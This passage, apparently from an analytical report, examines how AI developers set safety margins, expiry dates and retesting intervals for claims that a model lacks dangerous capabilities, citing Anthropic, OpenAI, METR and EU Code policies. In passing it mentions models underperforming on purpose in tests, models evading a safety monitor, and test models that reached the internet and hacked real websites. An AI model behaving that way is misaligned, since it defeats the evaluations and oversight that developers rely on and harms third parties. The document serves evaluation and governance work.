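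*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that there is no natural point at which to stop elicitation, because someone can always find a way to improve a model's performance. Evaluators could try to put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than any likely attacker, but the paper calls this "likely too conservative" and a poor use of resources. It leaves open how much effort is appropriate. If evaluators do less than attackers would, the developer needs a larger margin to cover the difference. It should then do more elicitation or accept a stricter limit on the score.

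The most conservative approach is to assume that the model has the capability. OpenAI has done this for hacking. Newer models raised its scores on capture-the-flag exercises from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, a gain of 2.1 in log-odds. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for hacking. Assuming the capability removes the danger of choosing too small a margin, but the developer can then no longer claim inability and must rely on safeguards.

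That adds expense and disrupts work even when the assumption is correct. Once OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of monitored work. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold on 18 August while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. Before release, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would initially cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and could interrupt legitimate work. Its later finding that Astra does meet the threshold justified the precautions. If a less capable model failed a very strict margin, the same precautions could cause similar expense and disruption with no benefit.

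### Confidence near the threshold

With a fixed margin, one model can pass and another fail even though they are almost equally safe. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* is the UK AI Security Institute's introduction to the template by Goemans and colleagues. The Institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence should decrease as test results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the tests represent the real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is underperforming on purpose.

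The eight gains in the table show how missing tools add to this uncertainty. If the threshold is 50%, two of the gains would be large enough to take a model that scores 5% across it, five would be enough for a model that scores 15%, and seven for one that scores 40%. These counts suggest that a developer whose model scores 40% needs much stronger evidence about missing tools than one whose model scores 5%. They aren't probabilities, because the eight comparisons are not a random sample and gains don't transfer reliably between tasks.

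The institute expects developers of more capable systems to add other arguments, such as that safeguards prevent misuse. Those arguments usually still depend on some inability claims. For example, a developer that relies on a monitor to catch dangerous behaviour may have to show that the model can't evade the monitor. Better tools could help the model evade it, so the developer would need a safety margin for this claim too.

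## Testing again and giving claims an expiry date

A safety margin has to cover every tool that could appear while a claim is in force, so a claim that expires sooner can have a smaller margin. Suppose the developer in the running example finishes testing on 1 January and claims that its model will stay below the threshold until 30 June. The set T then includes only the toolkits that a novice could get by 30 June. If someone releases a much better harness in July, that doesn't make the earlier claim false, but the developer has to test the model with it before making a new claim.

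The expiry date doesn't protect the claim against tools that already existed on 1 January. If the evaluators overlooked a public toolkit that was good enough, or an attacker had a private one, the claim was false from the start. The developer also has to predict how much tools will improve in six months, which is easier than predicting it for the model's whole life but still hard.

### Predicting a few months ahead

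The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 required the company to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", such as better harnesses. "Widely accessible" meant available to a group with moderate resources, which excluded methods that need confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. Staff also had to forecast how much further training and elicitation would raise test results before the next full round of tests. The policy described these forecasts as informal and the future effects as very difficult to estimate.

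Anthropic judged in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research in key fields. It relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. METR, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objected that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Five employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up and counted all five as believing that the model fell short, although one never answered the question directly.

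METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this mainly on its own tests and on months of use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It sent Anthropic the review on 27 April, when most of the three months had passed. If outside review takes this long, a short-lived claim may expire before the review is finished.

### Fixed dates and event triggers

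A developer can retest on fixed dates or after any event that might have made its claim false. Fixed dates work even if nobody has noticed a problem, and outsiders can easily check whether the developer kept to them. But a harness that comes out the day after a test may go untested until the next date. An event can trigger a test much sooner, if someone notices it.

A public score is the easiest trigger to define in advance. The developer in the running example, whose best result was 12%, could promise to retest within two weeks if anyone reported more than 20% with the same model on the same exercises. Other triggers could be a major new harness, a winning bounty entry or an incident.

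An incident at one company can also prompt a check at another. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its evaluations on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The review found incidents dating back to April. Models under test had mistakenly been able to reach the internet, and in three cases they hacked real websites, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The mistake was in isolating the tests, rather than in claiming that a model lacked a capability, but it went unnoticed for about three months until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

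### What the EU's Code requires

Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code combines dates with events. Before release, a developer must write a report for the EU's AI Office that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Under a separate measure, the report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so each developer writes some of its own triggers. The European Commission requires an update if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Besides the conditions on the developer's own list, the examples are:

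- The model's capabilities change materially, for instance through further training, "access to additional tools" or more computing time.
- People start using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one is involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- Developments undermine the earlier tests or materially improve testing methods.

A developer might read the words about additional tools as covering only tools that the developer itself connects to the model. The last example is harder to dispute, because a public harness that doubles a model's score clearly undermines a test run without it.

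If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model goes on the market. After other events it has "a reasonable amount of time", with no set number of days. It must also update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. The six-month rule does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources have not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

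The first exception is circular when new tools appear. A developer can't know whether capabilities have changed until it has tried the latest tools, but it may assume that nothing has changed and decide that no update is due. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points the developer chooses. The six-month rule also stops applying to an older model once it is no longer among the developer's most capable, which leaves only the event triggers, even if attackers still use the model.

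A new report may also contain old results, because developers don't have to repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. MCNAIR's review of Mythos 5.1 pointed to a similar problem. Developers should therefore date every test result as well as the report.

### How Anthropic's interval has changed

In September 2023, Anthropic chose to test its models every three months to keep track of improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It would also test them after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). The table shows what followed.

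| Policy from | Regular interval | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tests every 3 months | Fourfold increase in effective compute |
| October 2024 | Full assessment after 6 months of accumulated improvements | Fourfold increase in effective compute |
| February 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A significantly more capable or riskier model |

Anthropic finished its last round of testing under the first policy three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The company says the delay let its teams improve their elicitation, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. More frequent testing would not have fixed another problem the company admits: some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

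Anthropic's six-month interval from 2024 worked much like an expiry date. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure the combined effect of new prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning methods. The rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a model could need a full assessment even if nobody had changed it.

Anthropic has produced regular reports since February 2026. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report covers all the company's publicly available models and documents the evidence about what they can do, as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The policy also requires an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither requirement applies when a new tool makes an existing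 public model more dangerous.

The second report came out on 14 August and described the situation as of 15 July. If the third report takes the full six months, readers in mid-February 2027 will be relying on an assessment that is seven months old. Mowshowitz says that even the one-month delay before publication, which would have seemed fine a year earlier, now seems long. In less than a month, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra to confirming it.

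The reports also leave hacking out of their main categories of risk, which are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Mowshowitz finds this odd. Regular retesting would be most useful for hacking, because that is the field with the most evidence that new tools can transform a model's results. Developers that sign the EU's Code have to assess hacking risk, and the six-month limit applies to all of them, whatever their own policies require.

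### How often a claim will be false

A simple model shows how much the interval matters. Call a tool threshold-crossing if it would take the model over the threshold. Suppose such tools appear at random, on average λ times a year, and the developer tests every τ years and catches any that have appeared. At time u after a test, the chance that at least one has appeared is 1 − e^(−λu). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of the time that the claim is false:

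1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ).

If one threshold-crossing tool appears per year on average and the model is tested every six months, the claim is false about 21% of the time. It is true for an average of 12 months, until such a tool appears, and then false for an average of about 3.2 months, until the next test, so it is false for about 3.2 of every 15.2 months. Any particular six-month claim has a 39% chance of becoming false before its expiry date.

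The last column of the table assumes that each test has a 50% chance of catching the tool, so the tool goes undetected for one extra interval on average. Those figures are somewhat too high because they ignore later tools, which would give evaluators more chances to notice a problem.

| Interval between tests | Claim false, if tests catch every tool | Average time before a tool is caught | Claim false, if each test has a 50% chance of catching it |
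|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | 7 months | 61% |
| 6 months | 21% | 3.2 months | 44% |
| 3 months | 12% | 1.6 months | 28% |
| 1 month | 4% | 15 days | 11% |
| 1 week | 1% | 3.5 days | 3% |

The quality of the tests can matter more than their frequency. A claim is false 21% of the time with perfect tests every six months, but 28% of the time with quarterly tests that catch half of the tools. The quarterly tests would have to catch about 64% of the tools to do as well. Anthropic's reason for lengthening its interval is therefore sound if rushed tests were missing a lot, but the company has not published figures showing that they were.

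Better and more frequent tests also cost more. With the covering array described earlier, one round for one task cost about $16,000 in model fees. Monthly rounds would cost roughly $194,000 a year per task, compared with $32,000 for two rounds a year. A developer could save money by trying each important new tool when it appears and running the full set of tests every few months.

Retesting helps much less with tools that the tests can never include. Suppose half of the threshold-crossing tools stay secret, so that a secret one appears every two years on average. After a year there is a 39% chance that at least one exists, which monthly tests don't reduce. Retesting also can't show an improvement, even with a better harness, if a model already gets full marks on the test. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report on an unreleased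 model, in which Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in what models could do.

Faults can last through scheduled checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The fault was in the safeguards, not in a capability test, but a six-monthly schedule would have included at least one check in that time.

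### Estimating how often such tools appear

Nobody knows λ, the rate at which threshold-crossing tools appear, for any current model. It depends partly on how far the model is below the threshold, because a model just below it needs only a small improvement to cross it. Suppose a developer tests every six months and the tests catch everything. The claim is then false about 2% of the time if one such tool appears every ten years, and 57% of the time if four appear each year. The developer needs some estimate of λ to choose a sensible testing interval.

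Experiments that give an unchanged model a newer harness show that a claim about its abilities can become badly wrong within a year or two. Naptime came out in the same year as the benchmark it was tested on, and the reworked harness for InterCode-CTF came out the year after the original. Both produced large gains. But neither experiment was part of a regular series of tests, and researchers had set out to improve the scores, so the results don't show how often such gains occur.

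A developer could measure the frequency by keeping some older models and testing them every few months with the latest public tools, using the same tasks and budget each time. It would count how often a new toolkit raised a model's score above a fixed threshold. This would also show whether improvements continue after most people have moved on to newer models. Tools designed for a new model may not suit an old one, in which case λ would fall with age. An older model might instead benefit from tools written by a stronger model, as GPT-5-nano did in the experiment by Lou and colleagues.

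### When a claim fails before the next test

An expiry date limits how long a developer can keep making a false claim, but attackers don't have to wait for the next test. Incalmo's successful attacks took at most 54 minutes each. At that speed, a novice whose budget covered 66 attempts could make them all in about two and a half days, so even weekly tests would often come too late.

Goemans and colleagues provide for problems between tests with three steps, which they apply to novel attacks:

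1. The developer monitors the model, how people use it, and wider trends in hacking, probably with help from government agencies and groups that share information about threats.
2. If it finds a new risk, it revises the safety case under a written procedure and checks whether the risk is still acceptable.
3. If the safety case is failing, it follows an emergency procedure to take the model offline promptly.

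The same steps apply when a new tool for conventional attacks appears. Evaluators who follow leaderboards and code-sharing sites to improve their elicitation could keep watching them after release, and would begin the second step if a score rose suddenly.

The template lists two defeaters for this plan. The first is that harm may happen faster than the developer can detect it and respond. Barrett and colleagues, using illustrative values, calculated low confidence for this kind of response, which suggests the doubt is serious. The second is that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. Customers may have built products on it, and competitors may keep similar models on sale.

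The second problem would be smaller if a developer that postponed its tests past the expiry date had to strengthen its safeguards in the meantime. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar rule: if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Anthropic's 2026 policy relies more on published reasoning. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it says it cannot commit on its own to all the protections it recommends for the industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reason to want common rules, but it also means that a model that fails a retest may not be withdrawn. The EU's Code is firmer. It requires developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary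 if its risks are unacceptable or foreseeably soon will be, though the developer is the first to judge whether they are.

Developers can also renew a doubtful claim by changing the threshold. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to do this when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. He argues that they should need much better reasons for changing a threshold while a decision is pending. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and said the new wording better reflected the danger that concerned it. Mowshowitz accepts the new focus on replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to harm. A developer that changes a threshold at renewal should also report the result under the old one.

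### Models whose weights are public

None of these responses works once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can withdraw its own service, but people who have downloaded the model can keep using it and share copies. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight and a more future-proof account of the risks. The developer can still put an expiry date on its claim, but it can't recall the model after a failed retest. Its decision to release the weights therefore depends on a claim about every tool that anyone will ever use with them.

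If threshold-crossing tools appear once a year on average, the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability has a 37% chance of still being true after one year and a 5% chance after three. Even if they appear only once every ten years on average, the chance falls to 37% after a decade. Theft creates the same problem for a model its developer meant to keep private. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for improvements that thieves might make in the months after testing, but stolen weights remain usable for much longer.

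Developers can reply that an old model soon stops mattering. If better models are free to download, an attacker gains little from the old one, so its uplift may stay below the limit even as its success rate rises. The Code's exemption from its security requirements for a model when a more capable one is publicly available rests on a similar assumption. This is reasonable for a model that is already behind, but not for the first model published at a new level of ability, because attackers have nothing equally good to use instead.

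That developer could keep the weights private at first, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard, and publish them only after several rounds of tests with new tools. If no tool took the model over the threshold, that would be some evidence that such tools are rare, but strong evidence would take a long time to collect. After two years without such a tool, the rate could still be as high as 1.5 a year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be only a 22% chance that the claim still held a year after release.
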